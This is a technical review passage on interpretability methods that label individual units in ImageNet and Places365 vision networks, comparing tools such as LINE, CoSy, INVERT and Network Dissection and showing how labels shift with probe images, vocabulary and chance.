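More recent methods also use free labels but find them in other ways. INVERT, from *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), uses photographs with known class labels. For each class, it computes the *AUC*, the probability that a random image of the class activates the unit more than a random image outside the class. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The class with the highest AUC becomes the label, and INVERT can also join classes with "and", "or" and "not".

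LINE searches for a label by trial and error. Zaigrajew and colleagues start with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Then they repeat this cycle ten times:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the list of concepts and scores and proposes a new concept.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes five pictures of it.
3. The network under study processes the pictures, and the unit's average activation becomes the concept's score.
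4. The new concept and its score join the list.

At the end, the language model also proposes one broader concept that sums up the best ones, and the concept with the highest score becomes the label. For unit 1255 of a Places365 ResNet-50, the search started from "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, and no later concept scored higher. On average, the label came from the language model for a quarter of the units and from the ImageNet names for the rest.

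Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on two matched pairs, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 with a version for each dataset. This removes the difference in size that spoils the older pair. They publish labels for a few randomly selected units in the last layer of features:

| Network | LINE's labels |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | tank, airliner, necklace, black stork, potter's wheel, washer, bathroom fixture, great grey owl, trifle, oscilloscope, barber chair, stopwatch |
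| ResNet-18, Places365 | cab, fauna group, sweatshirt, studio couch, monitor, cauliflower, barber's chair, American coot, arid dweller, thatch house, swim suit, trolleybus |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | chameleon, geyser (twice), sea lion, Weimaraner, peacock, ptarmigan, turtle, Bouvier des Flandres, acorn squash, French horn, tape player |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | rapeseed, totem pole, marsh bird species, marmot, dam, miniskirt, suspension bridge, trolleybus, sliding door, bullet train |

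The ResNet-50s differ as expected. Seven of the 12 ImageNet units have animal names, compared with two of the 10 Places units, which are more often named after structures and vehicles. The ResNet-18s don't differ in this way, with two animal names in the ImageNet network and two or three in the Places network. A dozen units are too few for a firm conclusion, and the ImageNet starting words probably cause some scene units to be labelled as objects and animals.

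LINE labels unit 1364 of the Places365 ResNet-50 "miniskirt", with a score of 1.28, but "washbasin" came a close second with 1.22. CLIP-Dissect labels the same unit "bathroom". If the five generated images of washbasins had been slightly different, LINE's label might have been "washbasin", and the two labels would have seemed to agree.

### Scoring a label with generated pictures

When a label can be any phrase, there may be no collection of photographs to test it on. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an image generator to make 50 pictures of a label such as "polka dots", and measures how strongly they activate the unit compared with ordinary photographs. One score is again the AUC, here for separating generated pictures from ordinary ones. The other is the difference between the two average activations, in standard deviations.

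They checked CoSy on the final layers of four ImageNet networks, where the right labels are known. Right labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. For the last layer of features in two ResNet-50s, Kopf and colleagues report these averages over 50 units:

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 | 0.92 |
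| INVERT | 0.96 | 0.94 |

MILAN does no better than chance on the ImageNet network, partly because an image generator can make little use of a description like "similar patterns". CoSy therefore gives vague labels low scores even when they are true. INVERT, by contrast, has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC.

CoSy may also give correct labels lower scores for scene units than for object units if generated pictures resemble real scenes less closely than they resemble real objects. With the best prompt for each dataset, generated pictures of ImageNet classes had a similarity of 0.72 to real ones, compared with 0.64 for Places365 classes.

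Zaigrajew and colleagues ran CoSy on 100 units in each of their four networks. They also added a test that uses real validation images instead of generated ones. SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, estimates how well the label fits each image, and the score is the correlation between those estimates and the unit's activations. Each cell below gives the AUC, then the correlation. Describe-and-Dissect, the method from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, captions crops of the most activating images and has no fixed vocabulary.

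| Network | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97, 0.057 | 0.90, 0.041 | 0.85, 0.047 | 0.77, 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93, 0.051 | 0.89, 0.029 | 0.80, 0.020 | 0.85, 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97, 0.081 | 0.87, 0.033 | 0.88, 0.048 | 0.85, 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94, 0.036 | 0.89, 0.024 | 0.84, 0.016 | 0.84, 0.057 |

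LINE has the highest AUC in every row, but it has an advantage because it chooses labels by testing them with pictures from the same generator that CoSy uses. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 but was still higher than those of the other methods.

The correlations are a more independent test, and they change the ranking. LINE ranks first on both ImageNet networks, and Describe-and-Dissect ranks first on both Places networks. LINE starts from ImageNet class names, which should suit ImageNet networks better than Places networks.

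The AUCs show a similar pattern. LINE and INVERT, the two methods with an ImageNet vocabulary, score 0.03 to 0.05 lower on the Places version of each network. CLIP-Dissect scores about the same on both versions, and Describe-and-Dissect scores higher on the Places version of one network and marginally lower on that of the other. The lower LINE and INVERT scores are more likely due to the vocabulary than to Places units being harder to describe. The ordinary photographs also differ because they come from each network's own validation set, but that affects all four methods alike.

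With only the ImageNet names, the AUC was 0.92 for both ImageNet networks and 0.87 and 0.88 for the Places networks. LINE's language model could in principle make up for the missing scene words, but the search raised all four scores by about the same amount and didn't close the gap.

Missing words can't explain every difference between published scores, though. INVERT's AUC on the Places365 ResNet-50 was 0.94 in 2024 and 0.84 in 2026. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that the earlier study added Places365 class names to its vocabulary, whereas they did not. But INVERT's AUC also fell from 0.96 to 0.88 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, even though the vocabulary still included the ImageNet class names. The choice of units and other details of the set-up must matter too.

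All the correlations are very low. Even at the highest, 0.081, the label accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a unit's activation over the validation images. A perfect score was unlikely because few images show any given concept and SigLIP's estimates are noisy. Still, a label with an AUC of 0.97 can predict almost nothing about how the unit responds to most photographs.

CoSy checks only whether pictures of the label activate the unit, so it gives high scores to labels that are too narrow, such as "dog" for a unit that responds to pets. Oikarinen and colleagues found in 2025 that neither of CoSy's scores passes all their sanity checks.

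Little recent work on labelling compares the two datasets. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), for example, adds contrasting images to help a model find a more precise label. It covers ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and features of CLIP, and uses ImageNet for its label tests on everyday photographs.

### One unit, four names

Unit 285 of the Places365 ResNet-18 appears in two of these studies, and the tools disagree about it:

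| Tool | Label | Source of the words | AUC in CoSy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | attic (scene) | Broden | |
| CLIP-Dissect | attic | 20,000 common English words | 1.00 |
| MILAN, trained on ImageNet units | windows | People's descriptions of ImageNet networks | |
| LINE | studio couch | ImageNet class names and a language model | 0.95 |
| INVERT | spitz | ImageNet categories | 0.70 |

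Comparing these labels makes sense only if they describe the same unit. The first three come from Oikarinen and Weng, who examined layer4 and averaged each unit's map. Zaigrajew and colleagues report on both layer4 and "avgpool", the averaging step that follows it. The two are equivalent once layer4's maps are averaged. Units 589 and 1364 of their Places365 ResNet-50 appear under both names, with the same labels and the same typical top activations.

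The two studies very probably used the same weights too. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the ResNet-18 file from the official Places365 site. Oikarinen and Weng name only the architecture and the dataset, but CLIP-Dissect labeled unit 285 "attic" in both studies. A separately trained network would be unlikely to have an attic unit at the same position out of 512.

"Spitz" is a group of dog breeds that includes the Samoyed and the Pomeranian, so it is an odd name for a unit in a scene network. INVERT chose it because its vocabulary is limited. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the vocabulary as the ImageNet class names, but "spitz" is not one of the 1,000. It is a broader category in WordNet, the dictionary of word meanings from which ImageNet took its classes, so the vocabulary must also include some of these categories. It doesn't include "attic", which is not an ImageNet class, so INVERT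 had to choose the best match from the labels it had. Photographs of spitz dogs may have matched well because many show a pet inside a house.

The label's AUC of 0.70 is only slightly better than chance. In the tests by Kopf and colleagues, random labels for ResNet-18's output units averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so a random label could reach 0.70 fairly often. The score is therefore very weak evidence that the unit has anything to do with dogs.

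"Studio couch" also comes from ImageNet's class names, but it is a more reasonable label. The generated images of couches gave the unit an average activation of 2.33, close to 2.37, the threshold for the top 1% of its responses to ordinary photographs. However, LINE's prompts include a random camera angle and lighting, such as "wide angle shot" and "natural sunlight". Some of the images probably show a sunlit room with a couch, so the unit may be responding to the room or its windows.

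Three of the four labels for unit 285, "attic", "windows" and "studio couch", could describe parts of the same picture. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested labels by having an image editor remove the labelled object from Places365 photographs and running the edited photographs through the network again, though they don't report using this test on unit 285. In the Places365 ResNet-50, one unit's activation fell almost to zero when the volcano was removed, and another's did when the steam train was removed. However, the editor sometimes failed to remove an object or changed other parts of the picture. To test unit 285, one could remove the couch from some attic photographs and the windows from others. If the activation stayed high both times, "attic" would be the best of the four labels.

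## One network, different test images: how labels change

Four labelling tools gave unit 285 of the Places365 ResNet-18 different names. A single tool can also give a unit different names when the test images change. If a network's weights stay fixed while the probe dataset changes, any change in the labels must come from the test. Such experiments therefore show how much an ImageNet network and a Places network could seem to differ because of the test alone.

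### Pool table or horse

In 2022, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. One run used the 19,733 ADE20K images in Broden, and the other used the 10,103 Pascal images. In the last feature layer before the classifier, 123 of the 512 units passed the 0.04 cut-off both times. About half of these units got very different labels in the two runs (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix).

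| Unit | Label with ADE20K (IoU) | Label with Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 445 | car (0.20) | car (0.09) |
| 435 | runway (0.07) | aeroplane (0.19) |
| 318 | computer (0.08) | TV monitor (0.25) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |
| 446 | pool table (0.19) | TV monitor (0.09) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first three rows as agreement. This is generous but reasonable, since aeroplanes and runways often share a photograph.

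The appendix lists all 123 units, and only 24 have exactly the same label with Pascal as with ADE20K. Pascal labels 13 units as animals (horse, bird, sheep or cat), while ADE20K labels none that way. Whether this scene network appears to have animal units therefore depends on which set of images is used to test it.

The 123 units get at least 57 different labels with ADE20K and 45 with Pascal, a difference of more than a quarter within one network. The number of unique detectors in a network therefore depends on the dataset used to label its units. The 2017 counts of unique object detectors for the two ResNet-152s differ by only 12%, but both counts used the same images, so the new result doesn't invalidate that difference.

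Some of the disagreement arises because each dataset has its own list of outlined objects, so switching datasets changes the available labels as well as the photographs. For example, several units are labeled "plant" with ADE20K and "potted plant" with Pascal.

### How a shortage of dogs changes a label

Dogs are far more common in Pascal than in ADE20K. This difference can change a unit's label because the unit's mask always covers 0.5% of positions, even if its preferred object covers much less.

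Take an invented unit that responds most to dogs and slightly less to fluffy rugs. Assume that a dog fills 20% of a Pascal picture but only 4% of an ADE20K picture, which usually shows a whole room, and that rugs cover 1% of all ADE20K pixels:

| | Pascal | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a dog | 12.0% | 0.5% |
| Share of all pixels that show dogs | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| Share of all pixels in the mask and on dogs | 0.50% | 0.02% |
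| Share of all pixels in the mask and on rugs | 0% | 0.48% |
| IoU for "dog" | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| IoU for "rug" | 0 | 0.47 |

The mask covers every dog in ADE20K, but the unit still gets the label "rug".

The two datasets also frame the same kinds of scenes differently. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20K's show the whole bedroom.

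Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the disagreement isn't explained by units with several meanings, as unit 239 would be if it responded to both pool tables and horses. They found that both of a unit's concepts passed the 0.04 cut-off for only 7 of the 69 units.

This conclusion is too strong, because a concept can also miss the cut-off because it is rare. In the example, "dog" doesn't get above 0.04 with ADE20K even though the unit responds more strongly to dogs than to anything else. The real scores suggest that something similar happens with buses. Two units get a bus label from both datasets, with IoUs of 0.14 and 0.20 for Pascal but 0.04 and 0.07 for ADE20K. A unit that responds to both tents and buses could easily miss the cut-off for buses in ADE20K.

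Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared *concept directions*, using the TCAV method. For each of 32 fairly common concepts, they trained a linear classifier on the layer's 512 values to separate images with the concept from images without it. The classifier's 512 weights form the concept's direction. They trained one classifier per concept on each dataset and measured the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

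The cosine between the ADE20K and Pascal directions averaged about 0.08. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the resemblance is very weak. Yet each direction predicted its concept well on its own dataset, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20K and 0.88 for Pascal.

Two directions with a low cosine can still respond to much the same things. If a pillow unit and a blanket unit are nearly always active together, one classifier may put all its weight on the pillow unit and the other on the blanket unit. The two directions are then perpendicular, but almost the same bedrooms score high on both. Testing the ADE20K direction on Pascal images would show how much the two directions differ in what they detect.

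### Testing on units with a known label

Oikarinen and Weng also varied the probe images in their test on the output units of an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the right label is the class name. They measured how often CLIP-Dissect picked the right one of the 1,000 names. They also had it choose from 20,000 common English words, and measured how close the result came in meaning to the class name, where 1 means identical:

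| Probe images | Right class name | Similarity with common words |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% | 0.37 |
| Broden | 70.5% | 0.39 |
| ImageNet validation | 95.0% | 0.53 |
| ImageNet validation and Broden | 95.4% | 0.52 |

CIFAR-100 contains photographs 32 pixels across, from 100 everyday classes. Its training set, used here, has 50,000 images, as many as ImageNet's validation set, and Broden is slightly larger, so the number of images doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. Accuracy improves as the test images become more like those the network was trained on.

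The vocabulary also matters. With ImageNet images, the similarity is 0.97 when CLIP-Dissect chooses from the class names and 0.53 when it chooses from common words, since few single words match a name like "great grey owl". Switching to CIFAR-100 images causes a much smaller drop, from 0.53 to 0.37.

CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, but CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units (39%) and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units (37%). Its accuracy for all classes was not much higher, at 46.2%. Missing objects therefore probably explain only part of the drop in accuracy, and the poor quality of the tiny images may explain much of the rest.

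CLIP-Dissect can identify a concept that appears in none of the test images because it uses graded scores. A heron unit responds more to some pictures without herons than to others, and CLIP-Dissect can still label it "heron" if CLIP also scores those pictures slightly higher for that word. In one of Oikarinen and Weng's examples, pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs were enough to identify two heron units. Network Dissection can't do this, because an absent concept has an IoU of zero.

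### A bird classifier tested on scenes

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used probe images that had very little to do with the training data. They used scenes from ADE20K to label the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. Their method, an extension of Network Dissection, divides each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and finds the combination of up to three concepts that best overlaps with each range.

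In the strongest range, the best matches included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are high compared with the 2022 list for the Places365 ResNet-18, where the highest IoU with ADE20K is 0.22, although the two methods mark active regions differently.

The bird network's overlap with pool tables is real, although La Rosa and Gilpin say the network is hallucinating. For example, a unit that learned to respond to smooth green backgrounds behind birds might also respond to green felt, even if the overlap reveals little about how the network recognises birds.

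They also asked 100 people to rate the labels on a scale from 1 to 5. For comparison, they made a second set of labels from bird photographs and a list of bird-related words, with a segmentation model drawing the outlines:

| Labels for the bird network from | Fit to the active regions | Relevance to the task |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K scenes | 3.17 | 1.51 |
| Bird photographs | 3.32 | 4.30 |

The scene labels fit their images almost as well as the bird labels did, so checking a label against the images it came from won't show that those images were the wrong ones for this network.

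"Pool table" is also the ADE20K label for seven units in the Places365 ResNet-18. With Pascal, the same units are labelled aeroplane, bird, ceiling, food, horse, motorbike and TV monitor. "Pool table" comes up so often, in both a scene network and a bird network, that it is probably due partly to the ADE20K photographs. Perhaps many kinds of unit respond to pool tables because the tables are large, evenly coloured shapes with sharp edges.

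Labels can change even when the photographs stay the same. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled a Places365 ResNet-18 with ADE20K images twice, once with outlines drawn by people and once with outlines from the segmentation model. In the strongest activation range, the two versions shared only 56% of their labels. Some of the differences were small, such as "CD player" versus "video player".

### How often labels change by chance

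Some labels would change even with a new sample of the same kind of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure this with the *bootstrap*, a standard statistical method:

1. From a probe dataset of *n* images, draw *n* at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some images appear several times and others not at all.
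2. Label the unit using the new set.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label comes up.

If one label comes up nearly every time, it is stable. Otherwise, Yan and colleagues list the most common labels until they cover, for example, 95 of the 100 runs. On average, a unit's most common label came up in this share of runs:

| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
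| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional network) | 27.8% | 53.7% |

This gives a rough baseline for the ADE20K and Pascal comparison. If a label comes up with probability *p*, two runs both produce it with probability *p*². For the ResNet-50, *p* is 0.792 and *p*² is 0.63, so two runs of Network Dissection would disagree on at most about 37% of units. The ADE20K and Pascal labels differed for 99 of 123 units (80%), and were very different for about half. Chance could explain a good part of this disagreement, but probably not all of it. The baseline comes from a different network and a larger probe dataset, so the true share due to chance could be higher.

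Yan and colleagues also work out how the uncertainty depends on the images. If a share ρ of *n* images show a concept, the error in its AUC is, with 95% confidence, at most

√(ln 40 / (2 ρ (1 − ρ) *n*))

The uncertainty for dogs is 0.04 with Pascal and 0.14 with ADE20K. It is higher with ADE20K, even though ADE20K has almost twice as many images, because so few of them show a dog.

The bootstrap can't show how labels would change with a different kind of image, because it only resamples the images already in the test set. Unit 239 could be labeled "pool table" in all 100 runs with ADE20K and "horse" in all 100 runs with Pascal.

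A similar effect occurs in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated units in BERT. For unit 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each collection suggested a clear meaning for the unit, but these meanings were unrelated. Across four collections, the units they studied averaged 2.5 distinct patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

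### Should the test images resemble the training images?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images similar to those the network was trained on. To measure the similarity, they suggest keeping the network's features and retraining its classifier from scratch on the probe images to reproduce the original classifier's answers. The original classifier would score 100%, so a lower score suggests that the probe images don't contain enough information to recover the original classifier.

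For the Places365 ResNet-18, the new classifier reached 75.7% with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. This suggests that ADE20K is closer to Places365, as we'd expect. But ADE20K also has almost twice as many images to learn from, which could explain part of the difference.

Their advice to match test images to the training data is good for describing a single network, as the results for CLIP-Dissect and the bird classifier show. It causes trouble when comparing networks, because an ImageNet network is then tested on ImageNet photographs and a Places network on scenes. The hypothetical white-streak unit could be labeled a dog unit in one network and a waterfall unit in the other, even if it were identical in both.

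Zaigrajew and colleagues report label scores based on images matched to each network, so score differences between their ImageNet and Places networks could come partly from the images.

Using the same images for both networks avoids this problem, but those images may resemble one network's training data more than the other's, which is the objection to Broden. A mixture might be fairer. With Broden added to the ImageNet images, 95.4% of CLIP-Dissect's labels were correct, compared with 95.0% without it. Zhou and colleagues used a mixture of ImageNet and SUN photographs in 2014. But a mixture gives each unit a single label, so it can't show how much that label depends on either set of images.

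### Testing both networks on both sets of images

A crossed design can separate the effect of the network from the effect of the images. It tests both networks on both sets of images, with the same vocabulary and labelling rule throughout. Here are invented counts of animal units for two networks of the same size:

| | ImageNet images | Places images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network | 100 | 40 |
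| Places network | 70 | 30 |

When each network is tested on images from its own training dataset, the ImageNet network has 100 animal units and the Places network has 30, a gap of 70. When both networks are tested on the same images, the gap is 30 with ImageNet images and 10 with Places images, so the networks account for an average of 20 units. Switching between the image sets changes the count by 60 in the ImageNet network and 40 in the Places network, so the images account for an average of 50.

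The two averages, 20 and 50, add up to the matched gap of 70. This works for any four numbers. If the top row is *a* and *b* and the bottom row is *c* and *d*, then

*a* − *d* = ½[(*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)] + ½[(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)]

where the first half is the effect of the network and the second is the effect of the images. A matched comparison measures only *a* and *d*, so it can't separate the two. Testing each network on the other's images would even reverse the result, with 40 animal units for the ImageNet network and 70 for the Places network.

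The ImageNet network's lead also depends on the test images. It is 30 in one column and 10 in the other, a difference statisticians call an *interaction*. The interaction could arise because scenes show few animals, so many of the ImageNet network's animal units get other labels. If the interaction is large, the average lead of 20 can be misleading, and it's better to report both leads.

An interaction is also harder to measure. If each count has an independent error of about 5, the error is about 5 for the effect of the network but about 10 for the interaction. Bootstrapping the images would show how much of this error comes from the choice of images, and training each network several times from new random weights would show how much comes from the networks.

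None of the comparisons described so far uses a single measure to test both an ImageNet network and a Places network on the same two sets of images. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two sets of images but only a Places network. Oikarinen and Weng also varied the images, but only for the output units of an ImageNet network. The 2017 detector counts covered both networks but used only Broden images.

The choice of images may matter less when units are compared directly by their responses, without labels. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* pairs a unit in one network with a unit in another if both respond to the same images. With at least 25,000 images, generated pictures gave about 93% as many pairs as real photographs, and the overlap between the two sets of pairs was roughly 0.8. But switching from real to generated pictures is probably a smaller change than switching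 from pictures of birds to pictures of pool tables.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) uses a crossed design for whole layers, comparing 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. How similar two models appeared depended on the images, and varied most from set to set among models trained on labelled classes, as ImageNet and Places networks usually are.

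## Comparing whole layers instead of single units

Researchers can also compare two networks without labelling their units. They can test what a simple classifier learns from all the values in a layer, or measure how closely those values match the values in another network's layer. Neither method depends on a vocabulary of unit labels or a cut-off such as IoU 0.04. Both also capture information that several units encode jointly, which Network Dissection misses because it tests one unit at a time.

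### How a layer can hold a concept that no unit detects

Suppose two units both respond to soft furniture, more strongly when it is close to the camera, and the second also responds to armrests.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 2 minus unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, far away | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Bed, close up | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Sofa, far away | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Sofa, close up | 8 | 11 | 3 |

The difference between the two units' values separates sofas from beds perfectly, though neither unit is a sofa detector on its own. Unit 1 gives the same values for beds and sofas, and unit 2 responds more to a close-up bed than to a distant sofa.

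A *linear probe*, like the classifiers that TCAV trains, searches for such combinations. From the values *x* that a frozen layer gives for labelled images, it finds weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

is positive for images that show the concept and negative for the rest. In the example, weights of −1 and 1 with a constant of −1.5 would work. The studies of ImageNet and Places features mostly use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two groups, with some allowance for errors.

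Rotating the layer removed 80% of the unique detectors in a Places AlexNet, but a linear SVM can score images exactly as it did before. If *Q* is the rotation, *w* the SVM's weights and *x* an image's features, then (*Qw*) · (*Qx*) = *w* · *x*, so the rotated weights give every image the same score. A probe therefore measures whether a linear classifier can use the layer's information, regardless of the arrangement across units that detector counts measure.

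A probe can detect information that the network itself doesn't use. It can also miss information that is present if it has too few labelled examples to learn the right weights.

### What ImageNet and Places features are good for

In the 2016 dataset paper, Zhou and colleagues used linear SVMs to compare features from three network designs, each trained on ImageNet and on Places365. The features came from fc7 in AlexNet and VGG-16, and from the 1,024 averaged values just before the classifier in GoogLeNet. The SVMs had to classify pictures from eight other collections, four of them centred on scenes and four on objects. These are the accuracies on five of the collections, in per cent, and the average over all eight:

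| Features | SUN397 (scenes) | Indoor67 (scenes) | Caltech256 (objects) | Action40 (human actions) | Event8 (events) | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 42.6 | 56.8 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 93.7 | 72.3 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 56.1 | 70.7 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 90.6 | 69.9 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 43.9 | 59.5 | 75.2 | 65.4 | 96.1 | 75.7 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 58.4 | 73.3 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 91.0 | 70.1 |
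| VGG-16, ImageNet | 48.3 | 64.9 | 75.0 | 66.6 | 95.2 | 77.1 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 63.2 | 76.5 | 49.2 | 52.9 | 91.0 | 73.2 |
| VGG-16, both | 61.8 | 79.5 | 76.0 | 68.1 | 93.1 | 81.5 |

With AlexNet, Places365 features score 13.5 percentage points higher than ImageNet features on SUN397 and 20.5 points lower on Caltech256. VGG-16 is a better design than AlexNet, but using it doesn't make up for training on the less suitable dataset. The ImageNet VGG-16 does worse than the Places365 AlexNet on SUN397, and the Places365 VGG-16 does worse than the ImageNet AlexNet on Caltech256.

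Part of each advantage probably comes from overlap between the training and test classes. Places and SUN share many scene names, so the Places networks had already learned to tell many SUN397 classes apart. The ImageNet networks had probably learned to do the same for many Caltech256 classes.

ImageNet features have the higher average in all three designs, but this depends on which collections are included. The two AlexNets scored 91.3 and 93.0 on the SUN Attribute scene collection, so it could do little to raise the Places average, however good the features were.

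The Places AlexNet has detectors for more kinds of object in conv5 than the ImageNet AlexNet, yet its fc7 features are much worse at telling objects apart. The difference in layer doesn't explain this, because Places features again did better on scenes and ImageNet features on objects when Zhou and colleagues later trained SVMs on the last convolutional layer of each network.

A likelier reason is that the two tests measure different things. Detector counts measure matches with Broden's broad labels, while Caltech256 tests whether a network can distinguish 256 kinds of object. Many of those distinctions don't help to tell a kitchen from a bedroom. An ImageNet network can represent them in combinations of units, or in units too specific to count as detectors.

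The ResNet-152s fit this explanation, since the ImageNet version did best on some of the object collections despite having fewer unique object detectors than the Places version. The general link between more detectors and higher accuracy may also be weak evidence that detectors matter. Networks trained with labels have both more detectors and better features than networks trained without them, and this difference between the two groups produces a positive correlation even if the number of detectors makes no difference within either group.

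The last row of the table shows a VGG-16 trained on both datasets at once, with 1,365 classes. Its average of 81.5% is the highest. Picking the better of the two single-dataset VGG-16s for each collection would give an average of 81.2%, so one layer of 4,096 units does about as well as two specialised ones.

The layer's limited size therefore can't explain why ImageNet features work poorly for scenes or Places features for objects. More likely, training on one dataset does little to develop the features useful for the other task. The joint network was also trained on more photographs, about 3.1 million if it used all of both datasets, which may be why it beats both single-dataset networks on Indoor67, Caltech256 and Action40.

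### Explaining a class by its highest-weighted units

A probe's weights can also explain its answers. In their 2017 workshop paper, Zhou and colleagues trained linear SVMs on the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet ResNet-152 and a Places365 ResNet-152, using one averaged value per unit. They then looked up the Network Dissection labels of the three units with the highest weights for a class. The top units were two dog units and a person unit for "walking the dog" in the ImageNet network, and a plant unit, a grass unit and a fence unit for "picnic area" in the Places network.

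Both explanations make sense, but they can only include things that the frozen network already detects. Neither network was trained on a "walking the dog" class, so the SVM has to recognize it using the units that the earlier training produced.

Suppose a frozen network had no dog units. Most photographs of dog walking show a person outdoors, so an SVM might rely on units for people, grass and pavement and still classify many of them correctly. A reader of the explanation could conclude that dogs don't matter for recognising dog walking, when dogs were actually hard to detect from the frozen features. This kind of explanation reflects both the features and the new classifier.

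The size of a weight can also be misleading, because a unit's contribution to the score depends on its activation too. A unit with a weight of 5 and a typical activation of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score, while a unit with a weight of 1 and an activation of 4 adds 4. For single photographs, Zhou and colleagues therefore ranked the units by weight times activation. In the Places365 network, the top units for one photograph classified as "gardening" were labelled plant, grass, person, flower and pot. For one classified as "riding a horse", they were horse, fence and dog. The network misclassified another gardening photograph as "cutting vegetables", apparently because a table unit responded to the ground.

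A concept can also look unimportant because many units detect it. An SVM penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose ten identical dog units must have a total weight of 1. The penalty is 1 if one unit has all the weight, but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if each unit has a weight of 0.1. The SVM will therefore spread the weight, and no single dog unit will rank very high. This could be a problem in the ImageNet ResNet-152, which may have over a hundred dog units, although two of them still reached the top three for "walking the dog".

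### Are the concepts harder to learn than the scenes?

Some methods explain a network's answers using objects that people have labelled in the images, rather than the network's units. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple classifier that predicts the answers of a Places365 ResNet-18 from the objects in each photograph. In one example, the explanation for the answer "bedroom" used 37 concepts, including bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5) and, less plausibly, sky (+1.3).

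Like unit labels, these explanations depend on the test images. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K photographs, but plaything and road with Pascal photographs.

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the bathroom. If so, toilets should be at least as easy to learn as bathrooms. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear probe for each Broden concept and compared the probes' scores with the Places365 network's scores on scene classes. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes.

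The score is *normalised average precision*. Precision is the share of positive answers that are right, and it falls when the concept or scene is rare. Suppose a probe finds 60% of toilets and wrongly reports one in 1% of photographs without one. Its precision is 87% if toilets appear in a tenth of the photographs, but 14% if they appear in one out of 365. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated every score as if the concept or scene appeared in one of every 365 photographs, which makes scores for concepts and scenes comparable but also keeps them low.

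They then took ten random scene classes and the five most important concepts for each, according to an explanation method called IBD, which breaks a prediction down into contributions from concepts. Three of the ten show the range:

| Scene and its score | Concepts and their scores |
|---|---|
| Bathroom, 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Kitchen, 33.9 | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, door frame 2.8 |
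| Water park, 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

Over all ten scenes, 36 of the 50 concepts had lower scores than the scene they were supposed to explain.

The probes learned the concepts from the features of an ImageNet ResNet-18, but the network to be explained was trained on Places365. If ImageNet features hold less information about toilets and stoves, the concepts would get low scores for that reason alone. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried features from a Places365 network. They found no significant difference, though they give no figures.

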